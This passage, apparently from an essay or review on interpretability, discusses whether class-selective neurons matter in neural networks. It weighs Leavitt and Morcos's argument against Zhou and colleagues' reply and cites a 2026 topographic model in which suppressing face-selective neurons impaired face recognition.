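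The main reply comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that selective neurons can matter a great deal to particular classes even when overall accuracy hardly changes. This is close to what the strongest hypothesis on the list predicts, so by Leavitt and Morcos's own standard, a small effect on overall accuracy is weak evidence that selective neurons are unimportant.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) supports this reply. Its model develops clusters of neurons selective for the same category. Suppressing the 10 percent of neurons most selective for faces impaired face recognition, which did not depend in the same way on neurons selective for other categories. Activating the face-selective neurons biased the model towards detecting faces, whatever the image showed. The experiment shows that these neurons matter as a group, but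 not that the more selective neurons within the group matter more.
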